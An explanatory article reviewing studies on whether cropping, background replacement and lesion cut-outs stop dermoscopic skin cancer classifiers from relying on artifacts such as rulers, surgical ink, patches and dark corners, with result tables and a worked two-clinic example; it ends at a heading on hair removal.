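# Do cropping, inpainting and debiasing stop skin lesion classifiers from relying on image artifacts?

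## Image artifacts as shortcuts, and what removing one would mean

A skin lesion classifier is a program that estimates, from a photograph of a mole or another spot on the skin, how likely the spot is to be cancer. Most are neural networks trained on thousands of photographs with known diagnoses. When taking these photographs, doctors lay rulers beside lesions, draw on the skin with surgical ink and spread gel under the lens, and the lens often leaves the corners of the picture black. Researchers call these artifacts, a term that covers anything visible in a lesion image that is not skin or lesion structure, or that obscures them.

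Artifacts do harm when they correlate with the diagnosis in the training images. Suppose a hospital photographs most of its melanomas beside a ruler. A network can then lower its training error by giving every image with a ruler a higher cancer score. The ruler has become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training images but not elsewhere. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) found that networks score well above chance even with the lesion covered, so they are clearly using shortcuts of some kind. Researchers have tried to prevent this by cropping images, painting over artifacts and changing how the networks train. Judging whether these methods worked takes care, because a classifier can pass one kind of test while it still depends on the artifact or has come to depend on a different one.

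### What goes in and what comes out

For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs two probabilities, malignant and benign, that add up to one. Someone then has to choose a threshold for the malignant probability, above which the program calls a lesion malignant. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas (or, in some studies including this one, of all malignant lesions) that the program correctly identifies at that threshold, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it calls benign. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

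Accuracy is a poor summary because cancers are the minority. Of the 21,804 images in Nauta's study, 2,506 were malignant, so a program that called everything benign would be right 88.5% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random benign lesion. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC needs no threshold, but if the test images come from the same source as the training images, a shortcut works on both and raises the AUC, so the AUC cannot reveal it.

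The images are either ordinary photographs, called clinical images, or dermoscopic images, which are taken through a dermatoscope. This is a skin-surface microscope that the doctor usually presses against the lesion, often with a fluid or gel that makes the upper layers of skin more translucent. Doctors can then see structures below the surface, and *Automated Dermoscopy Image Analysis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* reports a 20–30% gain in diagnostic sensitivity over the naked eye.

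Most research on artifacts uses dermoscopic images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a public archive and has released datasets for a series of competitions. According to the ISIC Archive, the training sets grew from 900 images in 2016 to 25,331 in 2019 and 401,059 in 2024. The 2019 set pools collections from Vienna, Queensland and Barcelona, among others. Clinics differ in their equipment and habits, and these differences show up in the images. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023), in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, list slide scans, video stills, and glass or plastic lenses from 10 to 30 mm across, some of them scratched or dirty.

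### Seven artifacts

The most systematic count of artifacts is in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* by Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020). They recorded by hand which of seven artifacts appeared in each of 2,594 images from the ISIC 2018 set and 872 dermoscopic images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many deliberately difficult cases.

Dark corners appear because the lens is round and the picture is rectangular, and they remain unless the doctor zooms in or crops the image afterwards. As Pewton and colleagues point out, doctors can't zoom in when the lesion is large, so dark corners may correlate with lesion size, which dermatologists use in diagnosis. Hair is the patient's own and lies across the lesion. Gel leaves air bubbles trapped under the lens and a visible border where the gel stops. Rulers record size and appear as a straight-edged bar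 or as tick marks. Doctors outline the area of interest in red, blue, purple, green or black ink, which can change the score that a marketed classifier gives to the same lesion. The patches are coloured ellipses stuck to the skin beside the lesion, which Nauta and colleagues identify as colour calibration charts.

Artifacts can be grouped differently from the seven categories. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) uses a separate hand annotation with only hair, frames, rulers and "other", which includes dates and numbers, light reflections and dust as well as gel, ink and patches.

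Bissoto and colleagues then used their annotations to measure how strongly each artifact correlates with malignancy and to test whether a network can detect it. For the detection test, they trained a separate network for each artifact, once on whole images and once on images with a black box over 90% of the pixels. The table gives the AUCs of these detectors next to the correlations, which come from their workshop slides. A positive correlation means that the artifact is more common on malignant lesions. The last column is for detectors trained on whole ISIC images and tested on the Atlas, which has no gel borders or patches.

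| Artifact | Correlation with malignancy | Detector AUC, whole image | Detector AUC, 90% covered | Detector AUC on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | +0.08 | 0.956 | 0.807 | 0.860 |
| Hair | −0.08 | 0.940 | 0.793 | 0.870 |
| Gel border | −0.10 | 0.934 | 0.796 | – |
| Gel bubbles | +0.01 | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.795 |
| Ruler | +0.10 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.703 |
| Ink | −0.07 | 0.978 | 0.814 | 0.757 |
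| Patches | −0.13 | 0.982 | 0.979 | – |

The correlations are modest, but detection is very good. Six of the seven artifacts reach an AUC above 0.9 on whole images, and patches are detected almost as well with nine tenths of the picture removed. Detection is much worse on the Atlas, especially for rulers.

Modest correlations are puzzling if artifacts let a network score well without seeing the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations. A network may combine many weak cues into a strong one. Or, as they think more probable, it may rely on cues that people cannot see, such as slight differences in equipment or procedure between the places that took the pictures. Both explanations can be true. When they boxed out the lesion and replaced the background with an average image, a network still grouped together pictures that had contained patches. It apparently used the lesion's position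 in the frame, which nobody had annotated.

Small coefficients are also little comfort because a correlation between two yes-or-no variables stays small when one of them is rare, however reliable the cue. In the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded, patches occur in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in no malignant images. A patch in that set guarantees a benign label, yet the correlation is only −0.30. The strength of the link also varies a lot with the selection of images. Pewton and colleagues started with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, and found dark corners so much more common among the melanomas that they had to add 1,493 non-melanoma images with dark corners to balance the two groups, whereas Bissoto's coefficient for the same artifact was +0.08.

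Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) went through all 25,331 images of the ISIC 2019 training set for *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* and found dark corners in 9,187 (36%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). They also drew or corrected a mask for each case so that others can find the pixels to erase. The masks don't cover gel or patches.

None of these figures shows that a diagnostic network uses a given artifact. A detector trained to find rulers shows that ruler pixels are easy to find. Even when an artifact can be read from the diagnostic network's internal features, the network may not use it, as Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed on ISIC 2019 images in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a network on images without a synthetic artifact, the outline of a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to use it. They then audited the network on images where they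 had pasted the artifact mostly onto melanomas. A linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the network's features, attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artifact, and this share rose with the correlation between the artifact and melanoma in the audit images. Their own method, which weighs all candidate cues jointly, attributed under 1% to the artifact in the last two layers.

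### Removed, hidden or shifted

A remedy for a shortcut can have three effects. The cue is *removed* if the model stops using it. The cue is *hidden* if the model is unchanged but the cue no longer reaches it, for instance because a program first crops out or paints over the artifact. Reliance has *shifted* if the model now uses another cue that is correlated with the diagnosis. Accuracy on a test set can improve in all three cases.

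To find out whether a cue is removed, one changes only the artifact and looks at the score, an arrangement known as a paired test. The measure that Nauta and colleagues use is the mean absolute deviation. For each benign test image with a patch they compute

|P(benign | patch erased) − P(benign | patch present)|

and average over the images. For malignant lesions they do the reverse, pasting a patch in. The average says nothing about direction, so they also count how often the score moves the wrong way and how often it crosses the threshold and changes the diagnosis. The editing can itself disturb the score. To check for that they erased random ellipses of plain skin from images without patches, filled them in the same way, and looked at how far the score moved.

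Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, also compares every edit with edits known to be irrelevant, and gives a reason to measure the score rather than the number of changed diagnoses. Two shortcuts can together outweigh the real signal even if altering either one alone changes no prediction, so a count of changed diagnoses would be zero for a model that depends heavily on both. Heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on are weaker evidence than either measure. According to *CAMEO* (2026), which describes a training framework for skin classifiers, the popular GradCAM++ heatmap responds strongly to any sharp, high-contrast edge, so it consistently highlights rulers.

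To detect a hidden cue, the paired test has to give the model the original pictures, without the protection. If a program erases the ruler first, the pictures with and without a ruler are nearly identical when they reach the model, so the scores agree even if the model relies on rulers. If the scores differ on the original pictures, the protection depends entirely on the eraser, and erasers miss things. Nauta and colleagues found that published masks for the coloured patches did not always cover them completely. They enlarged the masks because they feared that the inpainting program, which fills an erased region with plausible skin, would use the leftover rim of colour to paint the patch back in. If the eraser is reliable, a clinic may accept a hidden cue, but the model is as dependent on it as before.

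A shift in reliance from one cue to another is the hardest outcome to detect, because it requires measuring reliance on the untreated cues before and after treatment. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration, using a dataset of car photographs called UrbanCars. In it, the type of car goes with the background 95% of the time and, independently, with an object placed beside the car 95% of the time. The paper reports how much accuracy drops when the background is unusual for that type of car, and separately when the object is. With standard training, which minimises average error over all images, the losses were 14.6 points for the background and 11.3 for the object. A reweighting method that had labels only for the background cut the background loss to 4.2 but raised the object loss to 26.9. With labels for both cues, the same method reduced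 the losses to 10.9 and 3.6. These magnitudes can't be assumed to hold for skin lesions, but dermoscopic images also have more than one cue.

Studies often don't measure a model's reliance on artifacts directly. They usually report its accuracy on data without the shortcut, but the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that this confirms only that the model avoids the known shortcut, not that it uses meaningful features. Trap sets, which link artifacts to the diagnosis in opposite directions in the training and test images, are a stricter test, but they also cover only annotated artifacts.

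### Two clinics

An invented example shows how a shift comes about. Clinic H contributes 500 images, 200 of them melanomas, and has rulers in 80% of its images and dark corners in 10%. Clinic G contributes 500 images with 50 melanomas, and has rulers in 10% and dark corners in 70%. Within each clinic neither cue has anything to do with the diagnosis. An image from H carries a 40% risk with or without a ruler, and one from G carries 10%. Pooling the two gives this:

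| | Images | Melanomas | Melanoma rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 450 | 165 | 36.7% |
| No ruler | 550 | 85 | 15.5% |
| Dark corners | 400 | 55 | 13.8% |
| No dark corners | 600 | 195 | 32.5% |

Both artifacts now predict melanoma, but only because they are associated with the clinic an image came from. Erasing every ruler perfectly and retraining deals with the first two rows of the table but not the last two, where dark corners still separate a group with a 13.8% melanoma rate from one with a 32.5% rate.

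Erasing the rulers and retraining the model makes it rely more on dark corners. Suppose that the two artifacts occur independently within each clinic and that the model has learned all it can from these cues. With rulers visible, it estimates the risk at 38.8% for a ruler alone, 26.0% for a ruler with dark corners, 22.0% for neither and 10.9% for dark corners alone. Dark corners therefore lower its estimate by 11 to 13 points, compared with 19 points after erasure and retraining. The estimated risk for a melanoma from clinic G with both artifacts drops from 26.0% to 13.8%, because the visible ruler had happened to offset the effect of the dark corners.

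Alavi proves something close to this for a simple linear model. Treating one shortcut never worsens accuracy on the worst-off group of images, but it can make the model misclassify particular groups it used to get right, because they lose this accidental support. In the logistic version of that model, which assumes that the cues are independent once the diagnosis is fixed, the weights on the untreated shortcuts don't change. Here the cues are not independent because both depend on the clinic, so the weight on dark corners grows.

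Erasing the rulers without retraining the model lowers its average estimated probability of melanoma to 17.6%, below the true rate of 25%. The model had learned that an image without a ruler is probably benign, and now every image lacks one.

The example also illustrates how weak cues add up. Rulers alone give an AUC of 0.64, dark corners alone give 0.62, and the two together give 0.67. Knowing the clinic would give 0.70. Erasing the rulers therefore lowers the AUC of a model that relies only on these two cues by just 0.05. If the two clinics' cameras also render colour slightly differently, a network that detects the difference can reach 0.70 even with both artifacts removed, and colour rendering is not among the seven annotated artifacts.

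## Cropping: the same lesion with and without markings

The simplest way to deal with an artifact beside a lesion is to crop it out of the photograph. The best-known test of this is *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, by Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) in Heidelberg. They photographed 107 nevi (ordinary moles) and 23 melanomas with and without surgical ink on the skin, using gentian violet, a blue-violet dye. They then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs by hand and had one network score the unmarked, marked and cropped sets.

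The network was a commercial product, approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The product in the group's follow-up study was Moleanalyzer-pro, from the German company FotoFinder, and the 2019 network was probably an earlier version of it. Nobody retrained the network for the experiment, so the differences between the rows below come only from the images.

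| Photographs | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | AUC | Nevi called malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% (79–99.2) | 84.1% (76.0–89.8) | 0.969 | 17 of 107 |
| Marked | 100% (85.7–100) | 45.8% (36.7–55.2) | 0.922 | 58 of 107 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% (85.7–100) | 97.2% (92.1–99.0) | 0.993 | 3 of 107 |

The last column follows from the specificities. Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58, and cropping brought it down to 3. Sensitivity could hardly improve, since the network missed one melanoma without ink and none with it. With only 23 melanomas, the true sensitivity could be as low as 86% even after a perfect score, so the study can't rule out that cropping causes some missed cancers.

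The AUC fell much less than the specificity because the ink generally raised scores. Most melanomas still scored above most nevi, but many nevi crossed the unchanged threshold. Of the 2,461 possible pairs of one melanoma and one nevus (23 melanomas and 107 nevi), the network ranked about 76 wrongly without ink and about 192 with it.

Winkler and colleagues suspect that melanomas carried ink more often than nevi in the training images, and that the network therefore learned to associate ink with melanoma. This is plausible, but ink was slightly more common on benign lesions in the ISIC 2018 images that Bissoto and colleagues annotated, so the product's training images would have to differ from those. The network may also have mistaken the dye for pigment. Blue areas within a lesion are a recognised warning sign of melanoma, and a network that had learned this sign correctly could still misread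 violet ink. Rebalancing the training images would help if the network had learned to associate ink with melanoma, but might do little if it mistook the dye for pigment.

### Scale bars

In the ink study, the marked and unmarked pictures were separate photographs, so they also differed slightly in angle or lighting. The follow-up, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021), avoided this by digitally adding scale bars in different manufacturers' designs to photographs of 130 lesions. This produced six sets with bars and one without, 910 images in total. The lesions were again 107 nevi and 23 melanomas under the same trial registration, so they are probably the same ones. By then the network had been trained on more than 150,000 images.

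Without a bar, sensitivity was 87.0% (interval 67.9–95.5), specificity 87.9% (80.3–92.8) and the AUC 0.953 (0.914–0.992). Four of the six bar designs lowered specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 43.9%, the network misclassified 60 of the 107 nevi as malignant, compared with 13 without a bar, and at 0% it misclassified all of them. Sensitivity stayed between 87.0% and 95.7%, with no significant change.

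Only two bars significantly lowered the AUC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520. At least two bars therefore greatly reduced the specificity while the network still ranked lesions about as well as before. A clinic that always used one of those bars could in principle restore the specificity by raising its threshold. At an AUC of 0.520 no threshold helps, because the ranking is close to random. Because the effect varies between designs, a network can also pass a test with one manufacturer's ruler and fail with another's.

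Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping scale bars out of images meant for a network unless specific countermeasures are in place, just as they advised against skin markings in 2019. At least one later study followed the 2019 advice. For *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification* (2023), researchers collected images at eight German university hospitals between April 2021 and October 2022 and told the dermatologists to avoid known artifacts such as skin markings. This is a good solution for new photographs, but it doesn't fix the archived images on which most networks train.

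### What else a crop changes

Cropping did more than remove the effect of the ink. If it had done only that, specificity would have returned to about 84%, its level on the unmarked photographs, but it rose to 97.2% (last row of the ink results). The network made 18 errors on the unmarked photographs (17 false alarms and one missed melanoma) and 3 on the crops.

Cropping enlarges the lesion in the image the network receives. Suppose a square photograph 1,000 pixels wide has a lesion 250 pixels wide in the middle. When the photograph is shrunk to a network's input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the lesion is 56 pixels wide. If the photograph is first cropped to 750 pixels, the lesion is 75 pixels wide in the input, a third larger. If the crop is flush with the lesion, the lesion fills all 224 pixels, and fine structures that had vanished in the shrunken copy are visible again. Cropping only recovers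 this detail if the original has enough resolution. A lesion 75 pixels wide in the original has to be stretched threefold to fill the input, which makes it blurry.

Cropping also removes the surrounding skin, including the strip next to the lesion that doctors use to judge how sharp its border is. That is why many crops include a margin. Cropping right to the lesion's edge also removes differences in apparent size, because a 3 mm mole and a 12 mm melanoma both fill the picture.

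A ruler removed by cropping could have been used to measure the lesion. *GraphDerm* (2025) embedded rulers and millimetre marks in synthetic dermoscopic images, trained one model to detect the rulers and another to estimate the physical scale of a pixel, and combined that scale with the image and patient data for the diagnosis. A cropping program could also use the ruler to estimate the scale before removing it.

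### How far zoom moves a score

Networks are sensitive to these side effects. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021), Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues trained three common types of network to tell melanomas from nevi, then tested them on several versions of the same lesion. One test set contained images rotated or zoomed by computer, and the other contained several real photographs of each lesion. In both sets, all three networks changed their output between versions of the same lesion. The researchers tried three remedies: training on more altered images, averaging the scores of several altered copies, and changing the network so that it smooths the image as it shrinks it. All three helped on the computer-altered images, but the gains on real repeat photographs were minor.

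In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues rotated and flipped images and changed their brightness and contrast. These changes led to a wrong diagnosis for between 6.5% and 22% of lesions, depending on the test set, even though training had included the same kinds of alteration. Repeat photographs from a single visit had a larger effect. Of 79 lesions that doctors at a San Francisco veterans' hospital had photographed more than once, 24 (30%) received conflicting diagnoses. The study did not test zoom, but it cites a 2018 study in which zoom changed the predictions of a network that performed as well as dermatologists.

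A 2026 conference poster by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, has the most relevant figures for the Heidelberg result because it covers the same commercial product. The researchers took 2,744 images of 385 lesions at magnifications of 30 and 40, at four rotations and in repeated shots. Going from 30 to 40 enlarges a lesion by a third, as the looser crop in the example above does. The malignancy score, which runs from 0 to 1, moved by 0.102 on average, and the diagnosis changed in 7.5% of cases (interval 5.8–9.2). Agreement was best for repeat shots, and was about the same across zooms as across rotations. The researchers call this high robustness, which is fair for a mean change of that size, but they advise against using the network on its own.

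At a rate of 7.5%, slight differences between pictures would change the diagnosis of about 10 of the 130 lesions in the ink study. But such changes correct some errors and create others, so they can hardly explain a net gain of 15 correct diagnoses. Cropping probably helped the network systematically, either by enlarging the lesions or by removing something else in the background, such as a scale bar, that had been raising the scores of nevi. The ink study did not include crops of the unmarked photographs. Comparing those crops with the uncropped originals would isolate the effect of cropping, and comparing them with the crops of marked photographs would show whether any trace of ink still mattered.

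A tight crop can also enlarge a lesion by far more than a third, and there is little evidence on changes that large. The closest comes from *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* (2025), which reported on 350 lesions that doctors had photographed both through a dermatoscope and as ordinary close-ups. The network classified 279 of the dermoscopic images correctly (79.7%) and 241 of the close-ups (68.9%). It missed 8 of the 106 melanomas in the dermoscopic images and 38 in the close-ups. Close-ups differ from dermoscopic images in much more than scale, however, so these gaps are an upper bound on the effect of framing.

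### Cropping the training images

The Heidelberg researchers cropped images for an already trained network. Cropping the training images instead removes the artifact before the network can learn it. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) did this by hand in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, after early experiments showed that their networks were using the coloured patches beside the ISIC nevi as cues. Their rule was to keep the crop roughly square, leave a margin no wider than the lesion's diameter, and exclude other artifacts where possible.

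The rule allows a margin of up to one lesion diameter on each side. At that limit, the crop is three diameters across and a round lesion covers only about 9% of it. A patch or ruler within one diameter of the lesion stays in the crop unless the person cropping can exclude it. Petrie and colleagues did not train a matching network on uncropped images, so their study can't show how much the patches had contributed or whether cropping ended the reliance on them.

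Petrie and colleagues were studying how much of a different kind of image defect a network can tolerate before its performance becomes unacceptable. They trained two networks on the crops, then added controlled amounts of blur, shake, colour shift, or brightness or saturation change to the test images. A result counted as below average if it fell short of the network's normal performance by more than the gap between expert and average dermatologists in earlier studies. Of these changes, blur most reduced the networks' ability to tell melanoma from other lesions. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel was harmless, but 2.17 pixels was too much, and 4.5 pixels cut one network's AUC from 0.92 to 0.62. Brightness could vary by 20% in either direction but not by 40%. Shifts towards blue did more harm than shifts towards red, and saturation barely mattered. Petrie and colleagues describe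 the exact figures as preliminary and want programs to refuse images outside such ranges.

The sensitivity to blur may also affect tight crops from low-resolution photographs. An enlarged crop of a small lesion lacks fine detail, much as a blurred image does, so cropping out markings can introduce a new problem.

*The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020) includes the comparison that Petrie and colleagues left out. Its baseline classifier, which used whole images, reached an AUC of 0.872 for melanoma. With crops that left a margin around the lesion, the AUC was 0.894 when people had outlined the lesions and between 0.883 and 0.892 when one of three networks had. None of these gains was statistically significant (p-values from 0.08 to 0.22). For seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, cropping produced a statistically significant gain, from 0.951 to between 0.966 and 0.969. Some images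 were classified correctly only when whole and others only when cropped.

Cropping should have lowered the whole-image classifier's AUC if the classifier had gained much from background shortcuts that were also in the test images, but it didn't. Either those shortcuts added little on this dataset or the sharper view of the lesion made up for their loss, and we can't tell which from the AUC alone.

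Cropping may also leave more of a shortcut in the image than expected. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks only on squares of 20 by 20 pixels cut from the four corners and the centre of ISIC images. Most of these squares show plain skin or black. The networks could still identify skin cancer in the ISIC 2018 set from squares of background skin. The paper reports accuracy, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a crop with a margin contains far more background than one of these squares, and whatever the networks used in the squares would remain after cropping.

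### Automatic cropping

Cropping by hand is impractical for a clinic that wants a fast answer, and it lets a person decide where the lesion ends, which is already part of the diagnosis. *Melanoma diagnosis using deep learning techniques on dermatoscopic images* (Jojoa Acosta, Caballero Tovar and colleagues, 2021) automates cropping with a Mask R-CNN, a network trained on expert outlines to propose regions that might be a lesion and give each one a probability. The program crops to a box around the chosen region, and a second network classifies the crop as benign or malignant.

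In one of their examples, the first network gave the real lesion a probability of 0.982 and a yellow patch beside it 0.505. The program correctly chose the lesion, but the patch's high score suggests that on an image with a faint lesion and a bright patch, an automatic cropper might remove the lesion and keep the patch.

Their best version reached a sensitivity of 0.820 and a specificity of 0.925 on the 598 test images of the ISIC 2017 competition. They present this as a clear improvement on the competition entries. The two figures are much better balanced, but the AUC of 0.872 is no better than the best entry's 0.874. All six versions used cropped images, so the experiment can't show whether cropping contributed to the improvement. The first version had a sensitivity of only 0.367, and most of the rise came from adding altered copies of the melanoma images and from longer training. The researchers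 also used results on the test images to choose which version to train further.

Jojoa Acosta and colleagues did not run their system on marked and unmarked photographs of the same lesions, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so either. The closest recent work addresses only parts of the problem. *CAMEO* relies on the fact that rulers in HAM10000, a widely used dermoscopic collection, tend to sit in the upper right corner. When identifying lesion pixels, it ignores the top 30% of the image across the rightmost 40%, and an outer margin of 20%. This needs no ruler detector, but it fails if the ruler is elsewhere and cuts into any lesion that extends into the excluded zone. The masks that Wegley and colleagues drew for ISIC 2019 would help with a proper test. With lesion outlines added, they would show how often an artifact lies too close to the lesion for any crop to exclude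 it.

### Where cropping can't help

The Heidelberg design is a very good test of whether a finished network responds to ink. The lesions and the network are the same, so the 38-point fall in specificity has to come from the second photograph, and it is much too large to be the usual variation between photographs. But the finding is about one product, and other researchers have since scored the same images with networks they trained on deliberately skewed data.

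The design gives much less information about cropping as a remedy. Cropping only hides the ink, so the next photograph that someone forgets to crop will get the same false alarm. The paired test also doesn't show what the network uses once the ink is gone. The AUC of 0.993 on the crops means that the remaining picture contained enough to separate these 130 lesions almost perfectly. That is encouraging because most of the remaining picture is lesion, but the score could also depend on hair, colour rendering or the margin of skin, each of which would need its own paired test. Some researchers replace the whole background with noise at test time, which removes the margin but leaves everything on the lesion.

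Cropping cannot remove hair or gel bubbles on top of the lesion, or ink drawn over its edge. It can remove dark corners from a picture of a small lesion, but not from one in which the lesion fills the field of view, so they would remain mainly in images of large lesions. A network trained on these crops could learn to treat dark corners as a sign of lesion size, which is information the cropping had removed.

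## Retraining on images with the background, hair or artifacts erased

Cropping leaves a margin of skin around the lesion and anything on top of the lesion. Researchers have therefore tried erasing the background, the hair or the artifacts from every image before training a network, and cleaning the test images in the same way. A network can't learn to link rulers with melanoma if it never sees a ruler. But it can still learn from the lesion's size and position, and from any marks the erasing program makes.

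### Replacing the background

Bissoto and colleagues erased the most. They used the ISIC 2018 images, which come with an outline of each lesion, and averaged all the training images pixel by pixel. In every training and test image, they then kept the pixels inside the lesion's outline and replaced the rest with the pixels at the same positions in that average. This gave all the pictures an identical background, without rulers, patches or dark corners. A plain colour would have done this too, but they wanted to disturb the network as little as possible.

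They trained one type of network on whole images and on three kinds of image that Bissoto and colleagues used in 2019 to hide the lesion. The table gives the AUC averaged over ten runs.

| What the network saw | Original background | Average background | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.048 |
| Lesion blacked out along its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.046 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.101 |
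| Black box over at least 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.113 |

On whole images, the AUC fell by 0.048, well beyond the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.012). It fell about twice as much when a box hid the lesion, because the network then had little besides the background to use.

The AUC may have fallen on whole images because the network lost shortcuts, in which case the earlier AUC was too high and the new one is more realistic. It may also have fallen because the network lost diagnostic information in the skin around the lesion. Sun-damaged or aged skin and extra blood vessels near a lesion are associated with a higher risk of skin cancer, and doctors also judge a lesion's colour against the patient's own skin, which the average image replaces. An AUC measured on images from the same source can't distinguish between these two losses. The AUC also fell on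 the Atlas images, which suggests that some useful context was lost, although a program drew the outlines for those images and may have drawn some of them badly.

The lower rows show how well a network can do with very little information. With the background replaced by an average image and the lesion blacked out, only the lesion's silhouette remained, and the AUC was still 0.727. Some of that performance is legitimate, since an irregular border is a warning sign of melanoma. A box doesn't show the lesion's border, but its size and position alone still gave an AUC of 0.670.

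To see what these networks had learned, Bissoto and colleagues picked a query image and ranked the others by how close their internal features in the trained network were to the query's. For a network trained on whole images, the nearest neighbours were lesions of different sizes in different parts of the frame, with a mixture of artifacts. For networks trained with a box over the lesion, size and position mattered far more, and large and small lesions did not appear together among the neighbours. Position mattered most when the background was also an average image, which led the network to group pictures that had originally contained patches.

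This is evidence that, with the artifacts gone, the network shifted to relying on the geometry of the photograph. Dermatologists use size, but nobody standardises the distance or zoom at which these images are taken, so a lesion's width in pixels is a poor guide to its width in millimetres. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers chose the queries by hand, judged the neighbours by eye, and compared networks whose input images hid the lesion. They did not show the same ranking for a network given the lesion on an average background, which is the version someone might actually use.

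Replacing the background also leaves in place any hair, bubbles or ruler marks that overlap the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues give this as one reason the method did not keep their networks from failing in tests that reversed the link between artifacts and diagnosis.

### Keeping only the lesion

Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, tested a version closer to what a clinic could run, in which a program outlines the lesions. They trained a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, on the ISIC 2018 outlines and used it to cut the lesion out of each image. On held-out ISIC images, its outlines scored 0.75 on a measure of overlap with the reference outlines, compared with 0.80 for the winners of the 2018 competition.

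They then trained networks to tell melanomas from nevi, using either HAM10000 or the ISIC 2017 images, which contain considerably more artifacts. For each collection, they trained five networks on whole images and five on cut-out lesions. Of the 688 test images, 200 came from the same collection as the training images. The other 488 came from the collection not used for training, the Portuguese hospital collection PH2, and university hospitals in Munich and the Heidelberg area. The table gives the balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for guessing.

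| Test images | Trained on HAM10000, whole | Trained on HAM10000, lesion only | Trained on ISIC 2017, whole | Trained on ISIC 2017, lesion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 89.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| The other collection | 58.9% | 61.0% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| PH2 | 63.2% | 84.4% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| German hospitals | 75.7% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 68.7% |
| All 688 images | 66.7% | 75.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% |

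Cutting the lesion out of its background raised the overall figure by 8.9 points for the networks trained on HAM10000, a statistically significant gain in four of the five runs. It made almost no difference for those trained on ISIC 2017. Maron and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reduce performance overall and is therefore a viable way to remove artifacts beside the lesion.

However, the gain depends heavily on PH2. On the German images, both kinds of network did worse with cut-out lesions, by 4.6 and 5.9 points. The researchers suspect that the U-Net drew poor outlines there, but they had no reference outlines to check them against.

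PH2 is unusual because nearly all its images have dark corners (184 of 200, according to a later count in *DermArtifactDB* by Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026). The networks trained on whole HAM10000 images had a sensitivity of 95.5% on PH2 but a specificity of only 30.9%, so they classified most of the nevi as melanomas. When Maron and colleagues cropped the images by hand, just enough to remove the corners, the specificity rose to 65.8% and the sensitivity barely changed (93.5%). The balanced accuracy reached 79.6%, so the crop achieved about three quarters of the gain from cutting out the lesion.

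AUC on PH2 improved less, from 0.894 with whole images to 0.928 with cut-out lesions. Dark corners in almost every picture would raise almost every score but leave the ranking mostly intact, much as one of the scale bars did in the Heidelberg experiments. A different threshold would have recovered much of the loss without any erasing.

The same crop affected the ISIC networks differently. Their specificity rose from 85.4% to 89.4%, but their sensitivity dropped from 82.0% to 67.5%. These networks had seemed to perform well on PH2, and nothing suggested a problem with dark corners before the crop removed them. Maron and colleagues think that both sets of networks had learned to associate dark corners with melanoma, to different degrees. They add that cropping also changes the resolution and may cut away part of a lesion.

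### When better outlines make things worse

PH2 comes with outlines drawn by a dermatologist, so Maron and colleagues also tested the networks with these in place of the U-Net's outlines. Balanced accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.0% for the HAM10000 networks and from 86.4% to 76.1% for the ISIC networks, although one would expect a small improvement. The ISIC networks' specificity fell from 82.4% to 63.2%.

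Maron and colleagues suggest that the U-Net outlines lesions in a characteristic way. Its outlines might include a certain amount of adjacent skin or have unusually smooth edges, and a network trained only on such cut-outs would come to rely on those features. If so, the cleaning added a new artifact to every image. An artifact like that doesn't predict the diagnosis, but it makes the classifier dependent on one version of the outlining program. A clinic that upgraded the program could lose specificity even if the classifier stayed the same.

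### How programs remove hair

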